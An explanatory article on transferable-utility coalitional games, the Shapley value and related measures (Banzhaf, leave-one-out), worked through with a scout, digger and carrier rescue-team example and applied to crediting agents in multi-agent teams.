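# Transferable-utility coalitional games as a measure of how much each agent matters to a team

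## What a transferable-utility game is and what it can measure

When a team earns one score for its joint work, we may want to know how much of that score is due to each member. The members may be salespeople who share a bonus, robots on a search mission or the separate models inside a forecasting system. A transferable-utility coalitional game (TU game) makes the question exact by assigning one number to every subset of the team, which is the score that subset would earn without the others.

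TU games belong to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory in which the actors are groups of players (Serrano, *Cooperative Games*, 2007). Game theory is usually dated to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists used TU games to study how people who gain by working together might divide the gain. Machine-learning researchers later used the same mathematics to measure importance. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys work in which the players are input features, data points, models in an ensemble or agents that learn from rewards.

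### The definition, and a rescue team

A transferable-utility (TU) game is a pair (N, v), where N is a finite set of players and v is the characteristic function. A player can be anything whose presence or absence the game describes, not only a person. A coalition is any subset of N, including the empty one (Serrano and some others use the word only for non-empty subsets), and the grand coalition is N itself. The function v assigns each coalition S a real number v(S), called the worth of S. By convention, v(∅) = 0, which sets the baseline for measuring contributions. A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, so v has eight values for three players and 1,024 for ten.

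For example, a rescue team in a simulated earthquake might have a scout A, a digger B and a carrier C. The worth of a coalition is the number of people it brings to safety in one exercise.

| Coalition | Worth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | No one works |
| A | 0 | A finds people but cannot free them |
| B | 6 | B digs where voices are audible |
| C | 0 | C has no one to carry |
| A and B | 18 | A sends B to the right places |
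| A and C | 0 | No one digs |
| B and C | 12 | C carries, so B can keep digging |
| A, B and C | 30 | The team covers all three jobs |

Below, v(AB) is short for the worth of the coalition of A and B, and so on.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). *Cooperation in Subset Team Games* (2009) describes it as the difference in outcome with and without the player. The marginal contribution of the scout, A, depends on who is already in the coalition. A adds 0 to the empty coalition and 0 to C, because neither A nor C can dig. A adds 18 − 6 = 12 to B, and 30 − 12 = 18 to B and C together. A therefore has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition it can join, which have not yet been combined into a single number.

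Measuring each member only by what the full team would lose without them counts some rescues more than once. The team would rescue 18 fewer people without A, 30 fewer without B and 12 fewer without C. These losses add up to 60, twice the number of people the team rescued, because someone whom B can reach only with A's help counts in full for both A and B. Adding up what each member achieves alone gives only 6, which is too low.

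The credits do add up to the team's worth of 30 if the players arrive one at a time and each is credited with the rise in worth on arrival. In the order A, B, C, the credits are 0, 18 and 12. In the order C, B, A, they are 0 for C, 12 for B and 18 for A. The credit for A, the scout, therefore depends on the order of arrival, even though the scout does the same thing in both cases. The Shapley value averages these credits over all the orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

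### Transferable utility in its original sense

The phrase "transferable utility" comes from the problem of dividing a gain, and it is a little misleading. In *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, Shubik (1966) imagines two people who jointly inherit a painting worth 100 to one of them and 80 to the other. They may not sell it, neither can afford to buy the other out, and cutting it in half would destroy it. They could toss a coin for it, which gives them expected gains of 50 and 40. But if both had plenty of money, and each unit was always worth one unit of utility to either heir, the first could keep the painting and pay the second. They could then divide the full 100 in any way, so that single number would describe everything the pair can achieve.

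Players transfer utility by paying each other money. In *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions that the phrase "transferable utility" tends to combine. The first is that player i's utility has the form uᵢ(x) + ξ, where x is the outcome and ξ is the money the player gains or loses. An extra unit of money then adds the same amount of utility whatever the outcome and however much money the player already has. The second is that the rules allow players to make side payments. Either assumption can hold without the other. Kaneko and Wooders note that the first is a reasonable approximation only while the payments are small relative to the players' incomes.

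Their example of three voters shows that what a group can do for each member depends on whether the rules allow side payments. The voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 value x at 10 and y at 0, while voter 3 values x at 0 and y at 15. Choosing x gives the highest total, 20. With side payments, the voters can divide the 20 as they like. For example, voters 1 and 2 might each give 5 to voter 3, leaving the three with 5, 5 and 10. Without side payments, the only possible results are 10, 10 and 0 from x, or 0, 0 and 15 from y. The worth of 20 is then a poor guide to what the group can do for voter 3.

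When players cannot transfer payoffs to each other, a game has to give each coalition a set of possible payoff lists, with one entry per member in each list. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) was an early contribution to the theory of such games. Serrano writes the set as V(S) and treats the TU game as the special case in which V(S) contains every list whose entries add up to no more than v(S). The single number v(S) can replace the set without losing information only in this case.

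### When the worth is a task score

Nobody pays the rescue team for saving thirty people, and the scout does not own eighteen of them or have any way to transfer six to the carrier. Measuring how much each agent matters therefore doesn't involve side payments or the players' preferences, which is helpful if the players are programs that may have no preferences.

Part of the transferability assumption still applies when there are no payments. The calculation subtracts worths and adds up the results, so a difference of 6 has to mean the same thing between 0 and 6 as between 24 and 30, whichever player brings it about. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines transferability in nearly the same way, as the condition that a given quantity is worth as much to one player as to any other. The paper covers methods for explaining a model's output, which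 involve no payments, so the condition can only be about the units of the score.

A transferable-utility game assumes that a team's value can be expressed as a single number, with equal differences in the number representing equal differences in value. A count of people rescued satisfies this easily. A league position does not, since the gap between first and second place may be tiny and the gap between second and third enormous. Scores that combine several goals are more awkward. If a rescue team should be fast as well as thorough, someone has to decide how many minutes are worth one life before the team has a characteristic function. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, sums up the economic version of the assumption as "everything has a price". With task scores, the analyst decides how much each goal is worth, usually in the reward formula, and every contribution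 calculated later depends on that choice.

### Superadditivity, and members who do harm

Many textbooks also require v to be superadditive, meaning that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any two coalitions S and T with no member in common, so that two groups never lose by merging. The rescue team's game meets this condition. For example, A and B rescue 18 and C alone rescues none, while the three together rescue 30. The inequality also holds for every other such pair of coalitions.

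Kaneko and Wooders include the condition in their definition of a game, which makes sense for dividing gains. They read v(S) as the most that S could obtain. Two groups that merge could always keep acting separately, so the most they can obtain together is at least the sum of what they could obtain apart. A measured score may not satisfy the condition, because it records what a group actually did, and the group's members may have hindered one another.

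Superadditivity can also fail when no member harms the team. Suppose the score is the share of questions a system answers correctly, and two models each get 70% right alone. Superadditivity would require the pair to get at least 140%. Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate their survey with a three-player game in which player 2 is worth 11 alone, player 3 is worth 14, and the two together are worth 23, two less than their sum. Player 1 adds 7 to an empty coalition, 7 to either of the others, and only 2 to both. The players' contributions overlap, but no player lowers a coalition's value. Every larger coalition is worth at least as much as the smaller ones inside it, a weaker property that *Coopetitive Index* (2025) and most of the literature call monotonicity.

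A harmful member also breaks monotonicity. If the rescue team gains a fourth member, D, who achieves nothing alone and blocks the tunnel when the others are at work, all four together might rescue only 24. D's marginal contribution to the other three is then 24 − 30 = −6. The subtraction still works, and the negative result is useful to someone who wants to improve the team because it identifies a member who lowers the total. Measuring importance therefore does not require superadditivity, though a particular measure may. *Measuring leadership and productivity in an organisational structure* (2025), for example, relies on superadditivity throughout.

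Members like D occur in practice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had language models work in self-organising teams and found that the teams fell short of their best member by between 6.3% and 41.1%, even when the models knew which of them was the expert. The models tended to compromise between their views when they should have deferred to the expert, and larger teams did worse. These results don't identify which members lower a team's worth, but they imply that some do. If the expert alone is worth more than the full team, then in whatever order the other members join the expert, at least one of them must lower the worth on arrival.

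### What the analyst decides before any calculation

A table of worths is only partly data, because before filling it in an analyst must decide who the players are, which score to use and what it means for a player to be absent. Each decision can change the result even if the team stays the same.

The analyst first has to choose the players. If B and C always work as a pair, it may be natural to treat them as one player, the ground crew. The game then has four coalitions, with worths of 0 for nobody, 0 for A, 12 for the crew and 30 for everyone. A's list of marginal contributions shrinks from four numbers to two, 0 and 18. The 12 that A adds to B alone is gone because the new game has no coalition that includes B without C. An analyst could also split B into two players, a digger and a shovel, and the shovel would get its own score.

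The choice of score matters at least as much. Suppose the agency that funds the team counts an exercise as a success only if at least 18 people reach safety. The worth is now 1 for A and B together, 1 for the full team and 0 for every other coalition. C, who added 12 people to the full team under the head count, now adds nothing to any coalition, even though C does the same work as before. The choice of task has a similar effect in experiments. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested 13 language models in teams of up to 30. On "disjunctive" tasks, where one member's right answer is enough, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member. When the task was to estimate a quantity, so that one model's error could offset another's, a team of five small models did better than any of its members. A weak model may therefore add nothing to a team on the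 first kind of task but help on the second.

Absence is the hardest of these to define and the easiest to overlook. In the voting example, voters outside a coalition can still vote. Voter 3 alone has a worth of 0 because voters 1 and 2 can still choose x, and Kaneko and Wooders give a minority only what it can guarantee for itself against the rest. In the rescue table, an absent scout is not on the site. Airiau states the usual simplification that a coalition's worth depends only on who is in it. Under that rule, one has to decide what the outsiders are doing and hold it fixed.

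For software agents, the decision is which stand-in to use, because a simulator has to run something in the missing agent's place. The stand-in for a scout might stand still or wander at random. Suppose B and C rescue 12 people with a motionless scout and 20 with a wandering one, which finds a few people by chance. Since the full team rescues 30, A's contribution to it is 18 with the first stand-in and 10 with the second. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which scores the members of language-model teams, shows this dependence by labeling every score with the chosen intervention.

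An agent's worth also depends on whether the others may adjust to its absence. If v(S) is the most that S can obtain, as in the economic reading, then B and C replan once they know that no scout is coming. The leave-one-out score in *Agents that Matter* changes one agent and leaves the others as they were. Suppose B and C would rescue 12 people without a scout, but 16 if they had time to practise without one. A is then worth 14 if B and C can adapt and 18 if they can't.

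## Why the empty coalition is worth zero

The rule v(∅) = 0 is as old as the characteristic function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the function in 1944 to analyse games of strategy, in which each player chooses a move and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's moves. They defined a coalition's worth as the total payoff it could guarantee its members whatever the other players did.

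Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003), in *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate*, set out the procedure. Take a coalition S and treat its members as one player, who controls all their moves and collects the sum of their payoffs. Treat everyone else as a second player, whose only aim is to keep that sum low. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that a finite two-player contest of this kind has a value, an average amount that the first player can guarantee by randomising between moves and that the second player can hold the first to. In symbols,

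v(S) = max over x, min over y, of the expected sum of uᵢ(x, y) for all i in S,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, x is a way for S to randomise over its joint moves and y is a way for the outsiders to randomise over theirs.

In one example, three players each pick red or blue, and each gets 1 if the number of blues is even and 0 if it is odd. A player facing the other two can toss a coin, which makes the number of blues even half the time whatever they do, so a single player is worth 1/2. A pair can also guarantee an even number only half the time, but it collects two payoffs, so it is worth 1. All three can agree to pick red, so together they are worth 3.

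Carpente and colleagues define the contest only for coalitions with at least one member and at least one opponent. The grand coalition has no opponent, so its worth is the largest total its members can reach. The empty coalition has no members, and its worth is 0 "by convention", which agrees with the formula because a sum over no members is zero. All three players still play and may collect 3 between them, but none of that money counts toward the empty coalition's worth.

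In the zero-sum games that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated first, v(∅) = 0 also follows from the rules. All the players' winnings sum to zero, so whatever a coalition S can secure, the other players must lose, and v(N \ S) = −v(S). The grand coalition N wins 0, so taking S = N gives v(∅) = −v(N) = 0.

Both arguments assume that a coalition's worth is a payoff to its members. The number of people who reach safety after an earthquake is not such a payoff, and it may well be above zero before any team arrives. For most task scores, the analyst has to set v(∅) to zero, but some scores are already zero for the empty coalition. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes pass a motion. A motion that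 nobody supports fails, so v(∅) = 0 follows from the voting rule.

### What the zero does in the algebra

Once v(∅) is fixed, a game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, uses Shapley's observation that every game is a weighted sum of "primitive" games, one for each non-empty set of players R. The primitive game for R gives 1 to any coalition that contains all of R and 0 to any other. This game's weight, c_R, is the part of the score that appears only when all of R is present.

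The rescue team of scout A, digger B and carrier C has four nonzero weights: 6 for B alone, 12 for A and B, 6 for B and C, and 6 for all three. They add up to 30, the number of people the full team rescues. The worth of a smaller coalition is the sum of the weights of the sets inside it, so A and B together are worth 6 + 12 = 18.

The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. It splits each weight equally among the members of its set. A gets half of 12 and a third of 6, which makes 8. B gets 6 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 17, and C gets 3 + 2 = 5.

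If v(∅) could be any number, the sum would need one more primitive game, the one for the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every coalition, so this game would give every coalition the same amount, which is the part of the score that requires no players. Each weight is split among the members of its set, and the empty set has no members, so no player would receive a share of this amount.

The zero also reconciles two things people want from a value. Young, following the usual definition, requires the players' shares to add up to v(N). Someone measuring importance wants each share to come from marginal contributions. If players 1, 2 and 3 join in that order, their marginal contributions are

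[v(1) − v(∅)] + [v(12) − v(1)] + [v(123) − v(12)] = v(123) − v(∅).

As players join one at a time, the sum of their marginal contributions adds and subtracts the worth of each intermediate coalition once, so those worths cancel. This holds for every order and any number of players, so the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), even after averaging over orders. That total equals v(N) only if v(∅) is zero.

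### Ten people who walk out by themselves

Suppose the exercise's organisers count everyone who is safe at the end, and ten people always walk out of the ruins unaided. Every raw score is then 10 higher than in the original game, so the empty coalition scores 10. Subtracting 10 from every score correctly restores v(∅) = 0 and recovers the original game. Changing only the empty coalition's score to 0 would wrongly credit the agents with saving the ten people who needed no help.

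| Coalition | Raw count | Subtract 10 from every coalition | Overwrite only the empty coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| **Shapley values of A, B, C** | | **8, 17, 5** | **11⅓, 20⅓, 8⅓** |

Subtracting 10 everywhere restores the original game, and the players share 30. Overwriting one cell makes them share 40, and each player gains 10/3.

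The value v(∅) enters only one of a player's marginal contributions, v({i}) − v(∅), which counts when player i joins first. Each player comes first in (n − 1)! of the n! orders, or one in n. In *Technical Note*, a paper on neural networks that treats input variables as the players, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the Shapley value as an average of averages. They take the player's average contribution to coalitions of each size from 0 to n − 1, then average those n numbers equally. Lowering v(∅) by b raises the size-0 number by b and leaves the others unchanged, so every player's value rises by b/n, here by 10/3.

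Even a player who does nothing gets the bonus. If an observer who never changes the raw count replaces the carrier, the overwritten game credits the observer with bringing ten people to safety whenever the observer arrives first, because the count jumps from a made-up 0 to the true 10. The observer's average over orders is again 10/3. The Shapley value still gives zero to a player who never changes a coalition's worth, but the analyst has changed the game so that the observer no longer fits that description.

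Since everyone gets the same bonus, the ranking and the gaps between players stay the same, but each player's percentage of the total can change. B's share falls from 57% to 51% and C's rises from 17% to 21%, and a larger offset would push all three shares towards a third. The bonus can also turn a negative value positive. A member of a three-player team whose true value is −2, and who therefore makes the team worse on average, would be given a value of +1⅓.

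Offsets can also be negative, as in a simulated task that deducts points for every second until the team finishes. If an empty site scores −50 and a team of three scores −10, the members have together improved the score by 40. Replacing the −50 with zero makes their values add up to −10 instead, so each player's value is about 16.7 points too low and a useful team looks harmful.

The effect of overwriting v(∅) depends on the measure. The leave-one-out score compares the full team with the team minus one member, so it doesn't change in a team of two or more, where it never uses v(∅). The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition a player could join, so the error shrinks as the team grows. An offset of 10 adds 2.5 to each Banzhaf value with three players, but only about 0.02 with ten, compared with 1 for the Shapley value with ten.

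Any positive offset also breaks superadditivity, which requires v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for disjoint coalitions S and T. If T is empty, this becomes v(S) ≥ v(S) + v(∅), which is false whenever v(∅) is above zero. The original game is superadditive, but in the raw count A and C are worth 10 each alone and only 10 together, because the same ten people are included in both solo scores.

### Reporting the offset as a base value

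Analysts can also leave v(∅) as it is, provided they don't promise to divide all of v(N). Beechey and colleagues take this course. They note that the usual convention is a zero, and that some work uses a fixed baseline instead. Their requirement of full division then reads

sum of the players' values = v(N) − v(∅).

People who explain machine-learning models often call v(∅) the base value and report it next to the players' values. For the rescue team, the report would be 40 = 10 + 8 + 17 + 5, where 10 is the base value and is not credited to any player. Subtracting 10 from every coalition's score would give the same player values, but reporting the base value also lets the reader recover the raw score.

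The convention suits models because a model's output is rarely zero when it is given no feature values. Beechey and colleagues mention a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, duration and cast. Suppose it predicts 8.1 for one film, and 6.5, the base value, when given none of the three features. The features' contributions then add up to the difference of 1.6, perhaps 1.0 for the genre, −0.2 for the duration and 0.8 for the cast. Without the base value, a reader could not tell from the total of 1.6 whether the film was rated highly or only less badly than most.

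If a model has several outputs, such as a probability for each possible class, Beechey and colleagues calculate a separate set of values for each output, with its own base value. For class probabilities, the base values add up to 1, as do the final outputs, so the contributions over all classes must add up to 0. A feature that makes one class more likely therefore makes the others less likely by the same total amount.

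*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* covers methods that score features by removing them from a model, including some that were not designed with game theory in mind. It proves that each method computes a game-theoretic index of a "possibly constant-shifted" game. The paper, like most of game theory, defines a game as having v(∅) = 0, and the constant shift makes a model's output meet that definition.

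The two conventions are easy to mix by accident. Zhang and colleagues let the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which makes sense if v(∅) can be any number. They also define a "dummy" player, one who has no interaction with the others, by the condition v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}) for every S without i. When S is empty, this becomes v({i}) = v(∅) + v({i}), which forces v(∅) to be 0. If v(∅) is not 0, no player can meet the condition, even one who has no interaction with the others. Subtracting v(∅) from the right-hand side fixes the definition.

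### Zero-normalisation sets a different zero

Game theorists also speak of "zero-normalised" games, and the name invites confusion. Zero-normalisation sets the worth of every single player to zero. It starts from a game in which v(∅) is already 0 and subtracts from each coalition what its members could achieve alone:

v₀(S) = v(S) − the sum of v({i}) for all i in S.

In the rescue team, only B can rescue anyone alone, so the value of every coalition that contains B falls by 6. B alone is then worth 0, A and B together 12, B and C together 6, and the full team 24. The Shapley values become 8 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C.

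Subtracting what each player achieves alone leaves the gain from working together, which is the interesting part if the players are bargaining. B could have had the 6 without anyone's help, so the parties can divide the other 24 and then hand the 6 back to B. The subtraction is harder to justify for a measure of importance, because B does rescue six people alone, and leaving them out shrinks B's lead over A from 9 to 3. In Young's decomposition, zero-normalising deletes the weights of all the one-player sets, whereas setting v(∅) to zero deletes only the constant, which no player had earned.

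The order of the two operations also matters. Zero-normalising the raw counts without first removing the offset would subtract 10 for A, 16 for B and 10 for C, leaving the full team with a worth of 4, because the ten people who walked out by themselves would be subtracted three times.

### Which state of the world counts as nobody

All of this assumes we already have a raw score for "nobody". The convention sets that score to zero after the shift, but it doesn't specify which state counts as "nobody", and an analyst often has several to choose from.

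In the film model, the amount the three features share depends on what "knowing nothing about the film" means. It might mean averaging the model's predictions over many films, which could give the 6.5 above and leave 1.6 to share. It might instead mean feeding the model one fixed reference film, say a two-hour drama with an unknown cast, which could give 5.5 and leave 2.6 to share. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* also lists retraining the model without any features, which produces a model that gives every film the same prediction. Two methods may also give the empty coalition the same value but differ on other coalitions. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways of averaging over unknown features, one that takes account of the known features and one that ignores them. The two averages are the same when no feature is known.

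For a rescue team, the empty coalition could be an empty site or, in a simulator, a site with three idle robots on it. If the idle robots block an exit, only seven people might get out, compared with ten from the empty site. Either number can serve as the offset, but only if the analyst treats absent members the same way in every other coalition. Suppose absent robots stand idle in all the other runs, but the analyst takes the empty coalition's score from an empty site. The offset is then 3 too high and every player's value is 1 too low. This is the overwriting error again, and no one would notice it from the table. Some work on language-model teams even uses the intact team as the empty coalition.

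A badly measured baseline and a real effect of leaving the site empty can produce the same numbers. If local volunteers dig only when no rescuer turns up, 22 people might reach safety without a team instead of 10, while the other seven raw counts stay the same. The full team then adds only 18, and the Shapley values drop by 4 each, to 4 for the scout, 13 for the digger and 1 for the carrier. A scout who arrives alone reduces the number of people who reach safety by 12, because the volunteers stay away and the scout cannot dig. The analyst can tell this case from a badly measured baseline only by knowing what happens at the site when nobody comes.

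## From fair division to a measure of importance, 1951 to 1985

A characteristic function lists what groups can achieve, but someone about to join a game wants to know what they can expect from it. Lloyd Shapley worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Princeton, first in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), and then in a 1953 paper. He reasoned that players can put a value on anything that might result from a game, so they should also be able to value the prospect of having to play another game, which is one possible result.

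Shapley illustrated his answer in 1967 with a landlord who owns a cornfield but does no work, and peasants who work but own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 60 if one of them works the field and 90 if both do. If the three people arrive in random order, the landlord is equally likely to find no peasants there, one or two, and so adds 0, 60 or 90. The landlord's share is the average, 50. The peasants are alike, so they get 20 each. Shapley called this a "fair division" and compared it with a competitive labour market, where each peasant would earn what the last one hired adds to the crop, in this case 30, leaving 30 for the landlord.

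A payment of 50 to the landlord is easy to defend, because nobody can grow anything without the landlord's consent. But 50 is a strange measure of how much the landlord matters to the harvest. It comes entirely from the assumption that removing the landlord also removes the field, so it measures the importance of the field.

### The axioms

Shapley's 1953 argument did not start from random arrivals. He listed properties that a value should have and proved that only one formula has them all. A value here is a rule φ that gives each player i in each game v a number φᵢ(v). Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, states three axioms from the 1953 paper:

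- Symmetry: if we rename the players, the values move with the names.
- Carrier: suppose T is a coalition such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, which means that players outside T never make a difference. T is then a "carrier", and the values of its members must add up to v(T).
- Additivity: if we add two games by adding each coalition's worths, each player's value in the new game is the sum of that player's values in the two old ones.

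Most later writers split the carrier axiom in two. The full set N is always a carrier, so all the players' values must add up to v(N). And if T is a carrier that doesn't include player i, then T with i added is also a carrier, with the same worth. The members of T already account for that worth, so i's value must be zero. This gives the four axioms found in recent work such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026):

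- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if i and j add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, their values are equal.
- Null player: a player who never changes any coalition's worth has a value of zero.
- Additivity, as above. (*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* uses linearity, which also covers multiplying a game by a constant.)

The newer symmetry axiom follows from the older one. If two players are interchangeable, swapping their names does not change the game, so their values must be equal.

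The name "efficiency" is slightly misleading. Serrano points out that dividing v(N) is efficient in the economic sense only if the game is superadditive, since otherwise the players might do better in smaller groups. With the fourth robot that blocks the tunnel, for example, the axiom requires the four values to add up to 24, even though the other three robots would rescue 30 without it.

### Why only one formula satisfies them

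The proof breaks a game into pieces so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each. These pieces are the primitive games in Young's decomposition. Many game theorists call them unanimity games and call their weights, c_R, dividends.

In a game with just one of these pieces, any coalition containing all of R is worth c and every other coalition is worth nothing. A player outside R never changes a coalition's worth, so it gets 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of R are interchangeable, so their values are equal by symmetry and add up to c by efficiency. If R has r members, each gets c/r. The same argument works for negative c.

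Every game is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way. To find the dividends, we start with single players, whose dividend is simply v({i}), and work up to larger sets:

c_R = v(R) − the sum of c_T over all non-empty sets T that are strictly smaller than R and inside it.

Narahari's *The Shapley Value* (2012) uses linear algebra to prove that the split is unique. There are as many unanimity games as numbers needed to specify a game, and none of them is a linear combination of the others, so they form a basis for the space of all games.

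Additivity lets us add up a player's shares of the pieces:

φᵢ(v) = the sum of c_R / |R| over all sets R that contain i.

The axioms therefore allow at most one rule. To show that such a rule exists, we can check the average over orders of joining, which is

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after. This rule satisfies all four axioms. In every order, the credits add up to v(N) and a null player gets 0. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order also swaps their credits, so their average credits are equal. A player's marginal contribution in a sum of two games is the sum of the player's marginal contributions in each game.

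The two formulas must therefore agree, and the unanimity games show why. In the game for R, whichever member of R arrives last gets all the credit. Each of the r members is last equally often, so each gets 1/r on average.

### The rescue team, worked both ways

The scout A, the digger B and the carrier C can join in six orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
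| A, B, C | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **17** | **5** |

The dividends give the same result without any orders.

| Set | Dividend | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | | 6 | |
| A and B | 18 − 6 = 12 | 6 | 6 | |
| B and C | 12 − 6 = 6 | | 3 | 3 |
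| A, B and C | 30 − 6 − 12 − 6 = 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **8** | **17** | **5** |

The second table also shows that all of the scout's credit comes from its share of results that needed someone else too, so there are no eight particular people whom the scout saved.

The Shapley value doesn't assume that players join a team one at a time in random order, which helps when the players are robots at a disaster, since they don't arrive that way. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, call it a common mistake to think that the value depends on a bargaining model in which players join in random order and demand what they add. The orders are a convenient way to calculate the value.

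### Young's theorem

Serrano finds it surprising that Shapley's axioms lead to marginal contributions, because only the null-player axiom hints at them. He also considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. Young dropped additivity and the null-player axiom and started from marginal contributions, in a result he circulated as a draft in 1982 and published in 1985.

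Young's condition, strong monotonicity, requires player i's value to be at least as large in game v as in game w whenever i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w. Young showed that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that meets this condition. He also noted that the proof needs only a weaker condition, now usually called marginality, under which a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

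The rescue team example shows how so little can determine the answer. The scout's four marginal contributions (0, 12, 0 and 18) stay the same if we delete the dividends of sets that don't include the scout, which are 6 for B and 6 for B and C together. So the scout's value must be the same in the game that remains, where the only dividends are 12 for A and B together and 6 for the full team.

In that smaller game, the full team is the only set with a dividend that includes C, so deleting the 12 as well doesn't change C's value. This leaves a single dividend of 6 and three interchangeable players, who get 2 each, so C also gets 2 in the smaller game. That game's total is 18, and A and B are interchangeable in it, so they split the remaining 16 and get 8 each. The scout's value in the original game is therefore 8, which we found without adding the values from two games.

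The same steps give the carrier 5. The digger, who belongs to every set with a dividend, gets the remaining 17. Young's proof uses this kind of induction, arranged so that every game along the way is superadditive. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a different proof and shows that the theorem also holds for several narrower classes of games.

Marginality is close to what people mean by importance, since it ties a player's score to the difference that player makes. Suppose the digger gets a better drill and rescues four more people in every coalition. The digger's value rises from 17 to 21, and the scout's stays at 8 because the scout makes the same difference as before. But the scout's percentage of the total falls from 27% to 24%. Percentages violate marginality, so an agent's percentage can fall even when its own contributions haven't changed.

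*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the Shapley value, in light of Young's theorem, as the rule that reflects merit as measured by marginal contributions. Merit in this sense leaves out effort, skill and cost. It also doesn't determine the formula by itself, because Young's theorem also assumes efficiency.

### Two other scores for the same team

If we keep the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms but drop efficiency, many measures become possible. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a family of them called semivalues, which are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions. The weight of each contribution depends only on the size of the coalition the player joins.

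The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition of the other players, so the scout's Banzhaf value is (0 + 12 + 0 + 18) / 4 = 7.5. The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the coalition of all the other players, so the scout's score is 30 − 12 = 18. Like the Shapley value, both depend only on a player's own marginal contributions. The three measures differ only in how much of each set's dividend they credit to each member.

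| Measure | A | B | C | Sum | Credit to each member of a set of r players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 8 | 17 | 5 | 30 | 1/r of the dividend |
| Banzhaf value | 7.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 1/2ʳ⁻¹ of the dividend |
| Leave-one-out score | 18 | 30 | 12 | 60 | the whole dividend |

The Banzhaf value suits someone who expects members to break down. If each of the other robots has an even chance of working on a given day, independently of the rest, the scout adds 7.5 rescues on average. The leave-one-out score suits someone with a complete team who wants to know how many fewer rescues it would make without one member. The Shapley value suits someone who wants to divide all 30 rescues among the members.

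In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use an extreme case to explain why leave-one-out scores can't serve as payments. Suppose the full team is worth 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Every player then has a leave-one-out score of 1, but there is only 1 to pay out. With ten players, the Shapley value gives each 1/10. The Banzhaf value gives each only 1/512, because a player adds value to just one of the 512 possible coalitions of the other nine.

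The three measures can also rank players differently. Suppose the rescue team gets a second digger, E, who can do everything B does but adds nothing when B is already there.

| Measure | A (scout) | B (digger) | E (spare digger) | C (carrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 11.25 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out score | 18 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

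Depending on the measure, a digger now matters more than the carrier, less than it, or the same amount. The leave-one-out scores are right for someone who has to cut one robot from the budget, since removing either digger doesn't lower the team's value. They would badly mislead someone who took the two zeros to mean that digging is unimportant and cut both diggers. These scores also happen to add up to the correct total of 30, so a correct total doesn't show that a measure has divided the credit sensibly.

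### Stability is a different question

Economists also judge a division by whether anyone would reject it. The core, which Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 and Donald Gillies brought into game theory in 1959, is the set of divisions of v(N) that no coalition could improve on by leaving. If the rescue team's 30 were money, A and B together would want at least 18, B and C at least 12, and B alone at least 6. The division 8, 17, 5 meets all these demands, as do 0, 18, 12 and 18, 12, 0, so the scout could get anything from 0 to 18.

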